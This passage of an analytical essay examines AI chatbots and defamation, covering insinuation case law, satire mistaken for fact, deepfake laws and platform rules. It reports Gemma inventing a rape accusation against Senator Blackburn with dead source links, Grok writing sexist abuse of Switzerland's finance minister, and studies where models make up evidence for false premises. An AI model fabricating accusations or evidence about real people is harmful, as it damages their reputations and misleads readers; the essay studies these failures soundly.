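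Chapin lost. In *Chapin v. Knight-Ridder*, Judge Hall (1993) accepted that a question can be defamatory if readers would reasonably take it as asserting a false fact, but wrote that "inquiry itself, however embarrassing or unpleasant to its subject, is not accusation". The reporter didn't know where the money went, Chapin had declined to tell him, and he explained in the article how he had reached his estimate. The estimate was higher than the contents' real cost of $5.50, which favored Chapin. Hall thought the article came closest to insinuating wrongdoing when it quoted a congressman who said nobody should "line their pockets", a remark the paper had reported accurately.

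So a "just asking" defense can succeed in an American court when the speaker really is asking. A joke about Orbach's road budget doesn't come from a reporter who tried to find out whether money was missing, and in the example no money is missing.

Courts disagree about whether defamation by implication requires that the speaker intended or endorsed the inference. New York Appellate Digest (2014) reports that a state appeals court adopted this requirement and also demanded an "especially rigorous showing" when the stated facts are substantially true. RCFP's *Defamation by implication claim must go to jury* (1996), from a press freedom group, describes a ruling more favourable to plaintiffs. A federal appeals court applying Minnesota law let a private person take such a claim to a jury, which could find a defamatory meaning in a statement that was innocent on its face.

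Supporters of the stricter rule argue that true facts about public life are always suggestive, and that a newspaper that had to answer for every suspicion it prompted could print very little. Critics reply that the rule rewards skilled insinuators, whose wording doesn't reveal what they intend but who do the target just as much damage. Virginia Defamation Lawyer's *Proving Malice in Defamation by Implication Cases* explains that, when the target is a public figure, actual malice is harder to judge if a statement has both an innocent and a defamatory meaning, because the speaker may never have meant to convey the defamatory one.

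The D.C. Circuit applied Mikva's test again in May 2026. The National Academy of Sciences had expelled the archaeologist Luis Jaime Castillo Butters after a former student accused him of sexual harassment, which he denies. In a news article about the expulsion, the academy's president said that members "need to be role models". In *Castillo Butters v. National Academy of Sciences*, Judge Ginsburg (2026) held that neither this quotation nor the academy's failure to correct the article's implication endorsed any accusation. Judge Henderson dissented in part, giving weight to the journalist's lead-in, which tied the quotation to the removals. The two judges in effect disagreed about how much of the surrounding text to attribute to the speaker.

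Castillo had more success with his ordinary defamation claim. The academy had announced that it expelled him for violating its code of conduct, and a lower court thought this couldn't be false because that was the academy's reason. Ginsburg replied that such a statement also implies the violation happened, which may be false even if the reason is honestly given. "Some residents believe Orbach took a bribe" has the same structure. A model that writes it can be right about what the residents believe and still pass on a false charge.

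### Lord McAlpine and the innocent face

On 2 November 2012 the BBC programme Newsnight reported a man's allegation that a leading Conservative politician of the Thatcher years had sexually abused him in a Welsh children's home. It didn't name the politician, and the man had mistaken his abuser's identity. Two days later Sally Bercow, the wife of the Speaker of the House of Commons, tweeted to her 56,000 followers, "Why is Lord McAlpine trending? \*Innocent face\*". McAlpine, a former Conservative Party treasurer who had lived quietly in Italy for years, sued her.

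Bercow argued that she had asked a neutral question. In *McAlpine v. Bercow*, Mr Justice Tugendhat (2013) disagreed, holding that a question can defame like any other form of words. He reasoned that Bercow's followers were mostly interested in politics, so they probably knew about the unnamed politician, and that nothing else explained why a retired peer was suddenly a popular topic. Readers would take "innocent face" as irony, he found, because someone who simply wants to know the answer has no need to advertise her innocence. They would conclude that she had supplied "the last piece in the jigsaw".

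Tugendhat then had to decide how serious the charge was. English courts distinguish between saying that a person did something, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect it, and that there are grounds to investigate. Bercow's lawyer argued for one of the weaker meanings. Tugendhat chose guilt, because the repetition rule treats a person who repeats an accusation like the person who first made it, and Bercow had supplied the name missing from the broadcast's accusation. Hollander (2013) reported the same day, in *Sally Bercow agrees to pay damages to Lord McAlpine*, that she had agreed to pay damages.

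In English law, "innuendo" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. The natural meaning of a text includes anything a reasonable reader could infer using general knowledge. An innuendo is a meaning available only to readers who know some further fact, and the claimant must show that some readers knew that fact. Tugendhat gives the example of a newspaper article that suggested a man had fathered an illegitimate child, but only to readers who knew the dates of his wedding and of the child's birth. He found that Bercow's tweet accused McAlpine in its natural meaning, and said that it would otherwise have done so by innuendo.

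The case is awkward for chatbots because "Why is this person trending?" is an ordinary question to ask them. If people in Orbach's town had spent the weekend reading about an unnamed official and a builder, a model that answered with a guess would supply the name. A model can also write something that seems harmless except to the few hundred people who know the missing fact.

### What a model could intend or endorse

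Tugendhat lists the publisher's intention as irrelevant to what words mean in English law, so the question of a machine's intentions mostly doesn't arise there. Mikva's test relies on evidence in the text, even though it seems at first to need a speaker with a mind. That evidence includes pointed comparisons and a suggestive order of facts, which a language model can write as easily as a columnist can. If Monaco is right that insinuation doesn't require a plan to deny it later, a model's lack of such a plan doesn't show that its output isn't insinuation.

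Intention becomes a difficulty when a court considers fault, because a public figure has to prove that someone acted with actual malice. The obvious candidates are people, such as a user who asks for a hint that Orbach steals and so intends the hint, whatever the model did. A company could also endorse an output by leaving it available after learning what it implies. *Law Proofing the Future* cites a similar argument by Volokh about people who leave their own online posts up after learning that they are defamatory.

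Camp's standard also applies to a model's answer, but the result depends on where the answer appears. When the answer appears below the request, a reader can reasonably conclude that the model wrote a hint because the user asked for one, which commits nobody to the charge. If the user copies the same text elsewhere without the request, that reading is no longer available.

### Gemma's answer about Senator Blackburn

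In October 2025 someone asked Gemma, a family of models that Google lets developers download, "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, quoted the answer in a letter to Google's chief executive (Blackburn, 2025). Gemma's answer was that during her 1987 campaign for the state senate, she was accused of having a sexual relationship with a state trooper, who alleged that some of the sexual acts were non-consensual and that she had pressured him to get her prescription drugs. The answer included links to supposed news articles, but they led to error pages or unrelated stories. The trooper doesn't exist, and her campaign took place in 1998.

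"Has she been accused?" was not strictly a loaded question, because the answer could be a plain no. But it put her name next to a crime, and Gemma supplied a story linking the two. Google has argued, in a lawsuit brought by the activist Robby Starbuck, that prompts induced its models' errors. That argument would be hard to make about a neutral yes-or-no question, which is how a careful person would check a rumour.

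Blackburn had raised Starbuck's case at a Senate hearing the day before the letter with a Google vice president, who answered that hallucinations are a known problem and that the company was working hard to mitigate them. On 31 October Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers. The company said it had "never intended this to be a consumer tool", according to VentureBeat's *Developers beware*. It kept the model available to developers through its programming interface.

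*Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, quotes at length a second letter that summarises Google's written reply. By her account, the company called such outputs unavoidable in all language models and considered it sufficient to have removed the model from AI Studio. She objected that developers had already built the model into hundreds of other products, and that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, didn't invent an accusation when given the same question.

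Her comparison with Gemini is a good argument against calling this error inevitable, though one answer without the error doesn't show that Gemini never makes it. She also accused Google of a consistent pattern of bias against conservatives. The letters describe invented charges against two conservatives, which is too few to establish a pattern, particularly without asking the same questions about their opponents.

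### How often models accept a false premise

Researchers have measured how models handle questions with false presuppositions, some of them about real politicians. Sieker and colleagues wrote 1,104 questions in German that placed the leaders of four parties at a rival party's conference. One asked whether the audience had possibly applauded when Janine Wissler, a leader of the Left party, stopped her magic show at the conference of the far-right AfD. The team put each question to three models three times, and seven people read the answers.

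GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, rejected the false premise in 84% of its answers and accepted it in 10%. Llama-3-8B accepted it in half of its answers, and Mistral-7B in 92%. When told that an AfD leader had held a language course at a conservative conference, Llama replied that the AfD had taken it badly and that some members had criticised it as cooperation with a party they reject.

GPT-4o accepted 18% of the likely premises, such as giving a speech, but only 2% of the unlikely ones, such as karaoke. It also did worse when the two parties were politically close. None of the premises involved wrongdoing, so the experiment doesn't measure accusations directly. But a believable charge against a mayor is also a likely premise, the kind GPT-4o accepted more often, and the model will usually have far less information about Orbach than about a national party leader.

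Lachenmaier and colleagues tested whether models that answer direct questions correctly also reject falsehoods built into loaded questions. They asked about German parties' published positions both directly ("Is it true that...?") and in a loaded form, such as whether voters had discovered that a party favoured something it actually opposed. GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly, but it accepted the falsehood in 41.4% of its answers to loaded questions and clearly rejected it in only 38.1%. Even where it had answered all six direct versions correctly, it rejected the false premise on all three attempts in only 52.7% of cases.

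They suggest that the models copy a human habit of avoiding open contradiction. The answers to direct questions support this, since GPT-4o was right 89.5% of the time when the correct answer was yes and 63.6% when it was no. A tendency to say yes might also help explain Gemma's answer about Blackburn, though nobody has shown that it does.

Those models date from 2024, and newer ones that reason before answering do only somewhat better. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into questions with five levels of presupposition, from neutral enquiries to demands for an article with citations. Even with reasoning on, models including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims. When the user demanded an article backed by evidence,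 the figure rose to 37–70%.

The team also read 240 failures by two open models, including the reasoning the models wrote before answering. In 43% of them, the models selected favourable facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented the evidence. In about 12%, they made up evidence, almost always because the user had asked for a written piece. A request for a mock investigation of Orbach "with sources" is of this kind. Such reasoning may also be the closest thing a court could find to evidence of an output's intended meaning.

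Models did better on the test closest to an invented charge against an ordinary person. Besides asking about a nonexistent lawsuit, *Apertus 1.5* tested whether its models would write a biography that identified a real private person but got the facts wrong. The models mostly refused. When they didn't, they added disclaimers or wrote something that nobody could reasonably connect with the person. Results varied a lot by language and by name.

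Training models to challenge every premise could lead them to reject true ones. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) found that methods which catch more false premises also reject more true ones. Asked to check premises about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 93–98% of the false ones but accepted only 13–33% of the true ones. With web search, it did much better on simple encyclopedic facts, accepting 76% of the true premises.

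They also read 100 real questions from chatbot users and found that about 13% contained a false premise. They therefore score a method as 0.13 × F + 0.87 × T, where F and T are its average marks out of 5 on questions with false and true premises. A method that averages 2 on false premises and 5 on true ones scores 4.61, while one that averages 5 and 3 scores 3.26. By this measure, simply answering the question beat every method designed to catch false premises.

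The formula is reasonable for general knowledge but less so for accusations, because it treats accepting a false claim of bribery as no worse than needlessly correcting a true one. It does draw attention to the second error, though. If a mayor has gone to prison for bribery, a model that tells voters there is no record of it has misinformed them about something they ought to know.

### Three kinds of hypothetical

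Whether the word "suppose" makes a request safer depends on what the user wants the answer to contain. It should help, because it shows that what follows isn't a report.

Some hypotheticals use a named person to ask about an office or an institution. "Suppose Orbach were convicted of theft. Who would run the town?" is a question about deputies and by-elections, and the answer would be the same for any mayor. Asking how a mayor could skim money from a road budget without the auditors noticing is also a question about the institution, and a reporter, a novelist or a worried councillor might have good reason to ask it. A model misreads such requests if it refuses them because they connect a name to a crime.

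A user might instead ask the model to suppose that Orbach took the builder's money and to write the emails between them. The emails would look like evidence, and people who saw them outside the chat wouldn't see that the premise was invented. One way to tell what the user needs is to ask whether a different name would do. A short story about corruption would lose almost nothing if its mayor had another name, but emails meant to make people suspect Orbach would no longer serve their purpose.

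Other requests use a hypothetical to get a verdict on the real Orbach, such as "Hypothetically, if you had to bet, did she do it?" Giving a percentage doesn't make the answer harmless. If a model with no evidence gives a figure of 30%, readers will reasonably infer that there are grounds to suspect her, which is one of the less serious defamatory meanings that English courts recognise. If there is a real case, the model can describe the reported evidence, the denial and the stage of the case, and leave the verdict to the court.

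### Good answers about Mayor Orbach

The question "Why did Mayor Orbach take the builder's money?" assumes that the mayor took it, and a model should address that assumption before answering. A model with web access should search first. If it finds nothing, it could write, "I don't know of any payment from a builder to Mayor Orbach. If you tell me where you read about one, I can help you check it." This rejects the premise without calling the user a liar or overstating what the model knows.

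Several answers that sound cautious are worse. "There's no proof she took the money" has the same flaw as the treasurer's reply, because people seldom mention a lack of proof about someone they consider innocent. "I can't discuss why the mayor took the money" is a refusal, but it still presupposes that she took it. "She has never taken a bribe" is true in the example, but a model has no way to verify it. If the search turned up a conviction, the model should answer the question.

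The model can treat "Suppose she were a thief. How would she hide it?" as a question about the office. It could explain that a dishonest mayor might split a contract into invoices small enough to escape review or pay for work that nobody did, and that auditors check for this by comparing invoices with finished roads. It should say that it is describing mayors in general, and leave out Orbach's relatives and the town's actual contracts. If the conversation is plainly comic, a silly method works better, such as burying the money in a pothole on Mill Street, the one place where the council never sends anyone. The theft is part of that joke's premise, and the criticism of the real mayor is that she doesn't fix the roads.

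The joke hinting at where the road budget goes is the hardest of the three, because the user has asked for the insinuation itself. In one version, the money reaches one street a year, and the mayor lives on it. Whether that joke is acceptable depends on whether those facts are true. If the town's accounts show them, the joke comments on something readers can look up, although putting the facts together still implies a motive, and a cautious writer would make the exaggeration plainer. If the model made them up, it has invented evidence for the insinuation.

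With no such facts available, the model can joke about the same subject without implying theft: "The town spent this year's road budget on a plaque for its oldest pothole. The mayor will unveil it as soon as someone builds a road to it." It can add a sentence explaining that it left out the theft because it has no evidence for it. Some users will find this tamer than what they asked for, and they're right that political comedy has always included hints of corruption. They can still write the hint themselves or give the model a real fact to work with.

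## Satire mistaken for fact, and the rules platforms made for it

Defamation law judges a joke by how a hypothetical reasonable reader would understand it, so a judge can hold that no sensible person would believe the joke even when some people did. Researchers have found that a small but noticeable share of the people they asked believe claims that began as satire. Platforms and lawmakers have written rules about labels, account names and manipulated video, but most of these rules rely on information that a language model doesn't have when it writes the joke.

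### How many people believe satirical news

Every two weeks for six months in 2019, researchers at Ohio State University asked a panel of Americans about ten false political stories widely shared on social media. Many of the stories came from satirical sites. *Too many people think satirical news is real*, published by Ohio State News, gives results for two of these sites. The Babylon Bee, a Christian satire site with a conservative bent, was the source of 23 falsehoods. For eight of these, at least 15% of Republicans called the claim "definitely true". One of the most widely believed was based on made-up quotes from Ilhan Omar, a Democratic member of Congress. The Onion more often fooled Democrats. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain of its claim that Kellyanne Conway, a White House counselor, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

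Those are the most striking results, and each comes from the party whose members were fooled more often by that site. Poulsen, Bond and Garrett, in *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*, used the answers of 480 panel members to analyse all 120 falsehoods, 48 of them from satire. On average, 7% of people called a satirical claim definitely true, compared with 9% for other falsehoods. The figures for individual satirical claims ranged from under 3% to about 16%.

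Some of those answers were probably insincere, because people sometimes endorse a claim that suits their party. In a similar survey after the 2020 election, the researchers included falsehoods they had invented, and about 4% of people still called them definitely true. Subtracting that 4% as a rough baseline suggests that about 3% of people sincerely believed the average satirical claim, which is enough to decide a close mayoral election. For the most widely believed claim, the figure was about 12%.

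The researchers rewrote each satirical headline as a plain statement before showing it to participants. "Confronted With Details Of Green New Deal, Ocasio-Cortez Claims Not To Speak English", for example, became a sentence saying that she had claimed not to speak English to avoid questions. They acknowledge that removing the humour may have made the claims more believable. But it also makes the survey a fair measure of what happens when satire is repeated without signs that it's a joke, since people who pass on a story rarely include its layout. The survey can't be used to determine where people got their beliefs. Some may have first seen a claim in the questionnaire and found it plausible.

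Claims from stories with more likes, shares and comments on Facebook were more widely believed, and this link was stronger for satire than for other falsehoods. At around 50,000 reactions, people's tendency to disbelieve satirical claims had disappeared. Poulsen and colleagues can't tell which caused the other. Repetition makes claims feel truer, so wide sharing may lead people to believe them. Or people may share satire more when it is easy to believe, which would give satirical sites a financial reason to write more of that kind.

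People usually believe falsehoods that favour their own party more readily than neutral ones, but participants were better at rejecting satirical claims when those claims favoured their party. The researchers suggest that people find jokes at the other party's expense funnier, and so recognise them more easily as jokes. If so, the effect would do little to help Mayor Orbach, because nothing in the builder story is funny.

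### What a satire label does

Labels can restore some of the lost context that shows readers a post is satire. Ohio State University's *Garrett and Poulsen Publish "Flagging Facebook Falsehoods"* (2019) summarises two studies of warnings on inaccurate Facebook posts. People were more likely to recognise a post as false when it was labelled as humorous than when it was flagged as disputed by fact-checkers. According to Ohio State News, they were also less willing to share stories labelled as satire, and they valued the warning.

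A likely reason is that the label "this is satire" explains how a false sentence came to be written. Poulsen and colleagues note that corrections work better when they address why someone was mistaken. A flag with only the word "false" leaves the reader wondering whether the publisher lied or the fact-checker is biased.

Readers also rated the source of a labelled story as less credible. That may not bother a comedy site, but some satirists want readers to be unsure for a few sentences, and a label at the top removes the uncertainty. The label also doesn't protect anyone who receives a copied story without its heading.

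### How well software recognises satire

Programs could separate satirical news from real news fairly well before today's chatbots existed, mainly by picking up on style. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, trained one small language model on about 67,500 real news articles and another on about 6,400 satirical ones. They then measured how badly each model predicted the words of a new article. For a passage of *n* words, the "surprise score" is

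S = −(1/n) × Σ log p(word | the words before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Unexpected words have low probabilities and push the score up.

A sentence about a late goal for Manchester United scored 5.86 on the news model and 7.93 on the satire model. The line "His job is raking the ocean waves flat so the sun can shine through" scored about 6.6 and 6.5. Lower scores mean a closer fit, so real news fit the news model well and the satire model poorly, while satire fit both rather poorly. Zhang and colleagues summarised each article by the mean, median, variance and range of its scores on each model, plus its number of sentences. A standard classifier then sorted the articles using these nine numbers.

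The classifier correctly labeled 96.8% of articles in a test whose satire came from sites absent from its training data. About 90% of the test articles were real news, so a program that always answered "real" would have scored about 90%. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed satire and false alarms, was 90.2 out of 100. It fell to 87.5 when the number of sentences was left out of the classifier's input, so part of the result came from article length, which has no bearing on whether an event happened.

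A method like this should do well on the bridge story about Orbach, because "mayor", "bridge" and "troll" rarely appear together in the news. It would probably struggle with the builder story, because saying that prosecutors have charged a mayor doesn't require unusual words.

*Deceptive Humor* (Reddy, Biradar and Saumya, 2025) studies jokes that carry false claims. The researchers collected false stories from Indian fact-checking sites and had GPT-4o turn them into 9,000 humorous comments in English and four Indian languages. Each comment had a satire grade from 1 (subtle) to 3 (obvious). Five trained annotators regraded the 900 comments in the test set, and the researchers measured how often various models matched the annotators' grades.

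The best model matched the human grade for 44% of the English comments and 39–44% of those in the other languages. Because the three grades weren't equally common, always choosing the most frequent one would score above the 33% expected from random guessing. In all four Indian languages, it would also have beaten the best model. In Hindi, for example, 115 of the 207 comments (56%) had the top grade, and the model scored 43%.

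The result is weak evidence about current chatbots. The best performer was mBERT, a small model that is older than any chatbot in use today. It was also trained on machine-made grades, which had only 36% agreement with the human grades on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. Part of the poor score therefore comes from disagreement about what counts as subtle. Every comment in the set was a joke, so the test doesn't measure whether a model would mistake a joke for a news report.

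While choosing a model to write the comments, Reddy and colleagues found that Claude often declined requests that combined humour with deception, whereas GPT-4o readily complied. Refusing to present known falsehoods as jokes is easier to defend than refusing the bridge story would be.

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, repeated satire as fact when they advised people to eat at least one small rock a day. The advice came from a 2021 article in The Onion. Google explained that few web pages discussed the question seriously, and that a geological software company had republished the article on its site. The copy was as absurd as the original but lacked the best clue that it was satire, the outlet's name. A satirical story about an obscure mayor could mislead a search tool in the same way, since it might be the only page that mentions both her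 and a bribe.

### Platform rules

A dispute over a meme strongly influenced Meta's approach to satire. In December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of the "two buttons" cartoon, in which a sweating figure can't decide which button to press. A Turkish flag covered the figure's face. One button was labelled with the claim that the Armenian genocide was a lie, and the other with the claim that the Armenians were terrorists who deserved it. Facebook removed the post under its hate speech rules. In May 2021, the Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review its moderation decisions, overturned the removal. Most members read the meme as mocking the Turkish government for denying the genocide while also justifying it, but a minority thought the satire wasn't clear enough.

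Facebook already had an exception for satire, but only in its internal guidance, so users couldn't know about it or appeal to it. The Board told the company to publish the exception and to give moderators the time and local knowledge to apply it. The exception Meta then published allows satirical content that would otherwise break its rules, but only if the offending elements are being satirised, or are attributed to someone else to mock or criticise them.

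That condition separates two similar jokes about Orbach. Suppose a story mocks a town blogger who sees bribes everywhere and accuses the mayor of taking one from a duck. The target of that joke is the blogger, for making the accusation. The builder story doesn't mock anyone for making the accusation, so its only target is Orbach. Meta wrote the exception with rules such as the one on hate speech in mind, but the same condition is useful for judging accusations.

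X's rules focus on who appears to be speaking. Since April 2025, X has required parody accounts to put a word such as "parody" or "fake" at the start of the account name, because screens often cut off the end, and not to use the same profile picture as the person they imitate. These rules address impersonation but do little about false accusations. A correctly named parody account could still post a made-up confession in which Orbach admits taking the builder's money, and anyone who copied only the text would lose the parody label.

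Since March 2024, YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic content, such as video in which a real person appears to say something they never said, but not scenes that are clearly unrealistic. In 2024 it also began to accept removal requests from people whose face or voice someone had imitated with AI. When it reviews a request, it considers, among other things, whether the video is parody or satire and whether it shows a public figure in sensitive behaviour such as crime. A video of Orbach haggling with a troll would need no disclosure. If she asked YouTube to remove a realistic video of her pocketing cash, it would have to weigh the claim that the video is satire against the fact that it shows a crime.

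### Laws on synthetic media

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. If the work is evidently satirical, artistic or fictional, they must still disclose the artificial content, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the display or enjoyment of the work, such as in the credits.

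The article has a separate rule for text. People who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The rule has no exception for satire, perhaps because jokes aren't meant to inform the public in this way. A satirist could argue that the builder story falls outside the rule because its purpose is comic, even though its readers take it as news. A resident who posts the story privately to a local group probably isn't covered either, because the rule doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use.

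More than half of US states have passed laws on election deepfakes, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen reported in The Washington Times (2026). Satirists have successfully challenged several of these laws.

The best-known challenge began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. In it, an AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". His lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say on their case page, *Kohls v. Bonta*, that he labelled the video as parody. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced it and signed two bills in September.

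One of them, AB 2839, allowed lawsuits against people who shared AI-generated, "materially deceptive" election content. Satirists could post deepfakes only if they labelled them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025). Kohls's lawyers say the required label was too large to fit on his videos. The other bill, AB 2655, required large platforms to block such content. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* says the bill targeted material that shows candidates saying things they didn't say and is reasonably likely to harm their reputation or chances of election.

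Judge John Mendez struck down AB 2839 in August 2025. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (Mendez, 2025), he accepted that California has a compelling interest in honest elections but ruled that it had gone straight to censorship when it could have relied on fact-checking and counter-speech. He wrote that requiring a disclaimer on parody would "kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, noting that the state itself couldn't say whether Kohls's video broke it.

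The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2655 for a different reason. Its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) holds that the law conflicts with Section 230, the federal law that generally protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what their users post. California appealed. In March, X's law firm, Cahill (2026), reported that it had filed its brief in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court, and that eleven outside briefs supported its side.

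Hawaii's law was broader and had no exception for satire. Act 191 made it a crime to recklessly distribute "materially deceptive media" in disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or changing how people vote. The ban applied from February to the general election in every even-numbered year. A disclaimer protected the distributor, but on a video it had to stay on screen throughout, in letters as large as the largest other text. The Babylon Bee sued together with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who wanted to post an AI-generated image of the governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels".

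To be allowed to sue, the plaintiffs had to show that the law arguably covered their jokes, and it covered only media that a reasonable viewer would believe. Hawaii argued that, by definition, no reasonable viewer would believe satire. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) rejects that argument, because people had mistaken the Bee's headlines for real news and fact-checkers had examined them. Evidence that its satire fools people helped the Bee in this case, though it would weaken a satirist's defense against a defamation claim.

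Judge Shanlyn Park found that the law failed because Hawaii hadn't shown that less restrictive measures, such as counter-speech, voter education and existing defamation law, would be inadequate. She was also troubled that it covered even a private message seen by one person, as the state's lawyer had conceded, and that it punished a mere risk of harm, whereas defamation and fraud typically require actual harm. On 30 January, three days before the 2026 restrictions would have begun, she barred the state from enforcing it. Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee Victorious in Challenging Anti-Free Speech Law in Hawaii* (2025), an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers updated in May 2026, says the state chose not to appeal and agreed to pay more than $118,000 in legal fees.

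In September 2026, federal judge Susan Watters ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking another new deepfake law, Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

The judges' objection to compulsory labels is consistent with the Ohio State research. Labels work because they remove doubt about whether a text is serious, but for some jokes that doubt is part of the comedy. The constitutional problem is that a state ordered the label, whereas a comedy site or an AI company that adds one by choice is making its own editorial decision.

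### Which rules reach plain text

Most of these rules concern pictures, sound and video, but a chatbot's mock news story is usually plain text. In the Hawaii case, the Bee's expert argued against singling out deepfakes because written misinformation can be just as convincing and spread as quickly. That is also a reason to give written stories some of the attention that lawmakers have given to video.

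| Rule | Who has to establish the satire | Signals that count | What remains restricted | Does it reach plain text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's satire exception | Meta decides, and a user can appeal | Who is being mocked, and the context | Violating content that isn't itself the object of the mockery | Yes |
| X's parody-account rule | The account holder | A word at the start of the name, a different picture | Passing as the real person | Yes, through the account name |
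| YouTube's rules on synthetic media | The creator discloses; YouTube weighs satire after a complaint | Realism, disclosure, the behaviour shown | Realistic imitation without disclosure | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | The professional user, whose work must be evidently satirical | Evident satire and an unobtrusive notice | Undisclosed deepfakes | Yes, but under a separate rule without a satire exception |
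| California's AB 2839 (struck down) | The person posting | A prescribed label | Unlabelled deceptive election content | No, it covered audio and visual media |
| Hawaii's Act 191 (struck down) | Nobody, as it had no satire exception | A prescribed disclaimer | Believable false depictions in election season | Doubtful |

It is unclear whether Hawaii's law covered written stories. It applied to "any information, including any video, image, or audio", which could include text, but its test was what a "viewer or listener" would believe, and it gave disclaimer rules only for video, images and audio. It also exempted developers of technology used to make deceptive media, except for services that knew the content was deceptive and intended to deceive residents. A company whose chatbot wrote the builder story would therefore probably have been exempt, even if the user who distributed it was not.

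### Judging a post and writing one

A moderator who reviews the builder story can look at the account that posted it, its earlier posts and the replies. If half the people replying demand the mayor's resignation, many readers have taken the joke as fact, and the platform can label the story, limit its spread or take it down. A model has only the user's request and perhaps a system prompt saying that it works for a comedy site. It writes the story before any account has posted it or anyone has reacted to it, and it can't withdraw the text later.

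Rules that depend on the setting therefore don't transfer well to language models. A model can't rely on the word "parody" in an account name because any account could post the text, and it produces the text before someone like Orbach can complain. It can still apply Meta's test of who is being mocked and, like YouTube, treat a realistic depiction of a crime as a reason for caution.

A model can also control which signals are in the text itself. The way Poulsen and colleagues prepared their survey suggests a simple check, which is to reduce the story to one plain sentence and consider how a stranger would read it. "Mayor Orbach sold the town bridge to a troll" is still obviously a joke. "Prosecutors charged Mayor Orbach with taking 40,000 euros from a builder" is an ordinary accusation, even if the money arrived on a donkey in the original, because people who retell the story will drop the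 donkey. The joke is safest when the act attributed to Orbach is itself absurd.

This check is stricter than American defamation law, under which judges consider the whole text. It would count against much professional satire, including Esquire's joke about the recalled book, which depended on a knowledgeable audience. When readers may lack that knowledge, there is more reason for a model to make the absurdity central to the story or ask the user where it will appear. The user's answer may be untrue, but one such as "in the residents' group, as a prank" indicates that readers won't know the story is a joke.

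## Insults without a false claim: roasts on request

If a chatbot calls Mayor Orbach a braying donkey, she has no defamation claim, because the insult makes no factual claim that could be proved true or false. In many countries she could still complain to the police under insult laws, which protect a person's dignity, or "honour" in older statutes, rather than their reputation. A court hearing an insult case wouldn't consider whether the insult was true.

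Insult is a crime in Switzerland and Germany but is largely legal in the United States. The best-known exception is "fighting words", face-to-face insults that are likely to start a fight, and an online post hardly fits that definition. The U.S. Supreme Court protected even Hustler's parody of Jerry Falwell, which was sexual and meant to hurt him.

### The roast of Karin Keller-Sutter

In early 2026, users of X were asking Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to roast people as crudely as it could. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1437* collects press reports about one of these roasts. On 10 March, a user asked Grok in German to roast Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss finance minister, who had held the country's rotating presidency in 2025. The user called her "my favourite chick" and asked for crude street language, according to The Next Web's *A former Swiss president just filed criminal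 charges over AI-generated abuse* (2026).

Grok complied, and Reuters' *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post* (2026) reports that its answer used expletives about the minister and her work. Other outlets and the minister's staff called the answer sexist. Grok then offered to write something more extreme or to roast someone else. The press accounts describe abuse but mention no accusation of wrongdoing.

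The user had deleted the exchange by 12 March and later told a Swiss newspaper that it was a "harmless technical exercise" to see what Grok could do. Keller-Sutter still filed a criminal complaint for insult and defamation. The Next Web dates the complaint to 20 March, but Bloomberg's *Swiss Finance Minister Sues Over Grok's Sexist Outburst* (2026) reports that the Bern attorney-general's office gave the date as 24 March. The complaint is against "persons unknown" because her ministry knew the user only by a screen name.

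She also asked the prosecutors to examine the people responsible at X, not only the user. Her spokesperson, quoted by Hirt and Luthi for Reuters, said they should consider whether those people made Grok available knowing, or even intending, that others could use it to commit crimes, or whether they breached a duty of care. The second allegation needs much less proof about what anyone at X was thinking, because a company can breach its duty of care without wanting anyone to be insulted.

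The Bern public prosecutor's office then opened an investigation for insult and defamation, according to Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister's chatbot misogyny complaint*. A week after that news came out, Keller-Sutter spoke publicly about the case for the first time, calling it "of criminal relevance" and saying that she was fighting for decency, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister fights for 'decency' against Grok*. By early December 2026 there had been no news of a charge, a penalty order or a decision to drop the case.

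### How Swiss law sorts the lines of a roast

Article 177 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) makes it an offence to attack someone's honour in speech, writing, pictures or gestures. The maximum penalty is 90 daily penalty units, a fine scaled to the offender's means. A court may waive the penalty if the insulted person directly provoked the insult by improper behaviour or immediately insulted the offender in return.

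Defamation under Article 173 requires the speaker to communicate to a third party an accusation or suspicion of dishonourable conduct, or of something else that could damage a reputation. Someone who passes the accusation on is also liable. If the speaker knows it is false, the offence becomes wilful defamation under Article 174, which is punishable by up to three years in prison.

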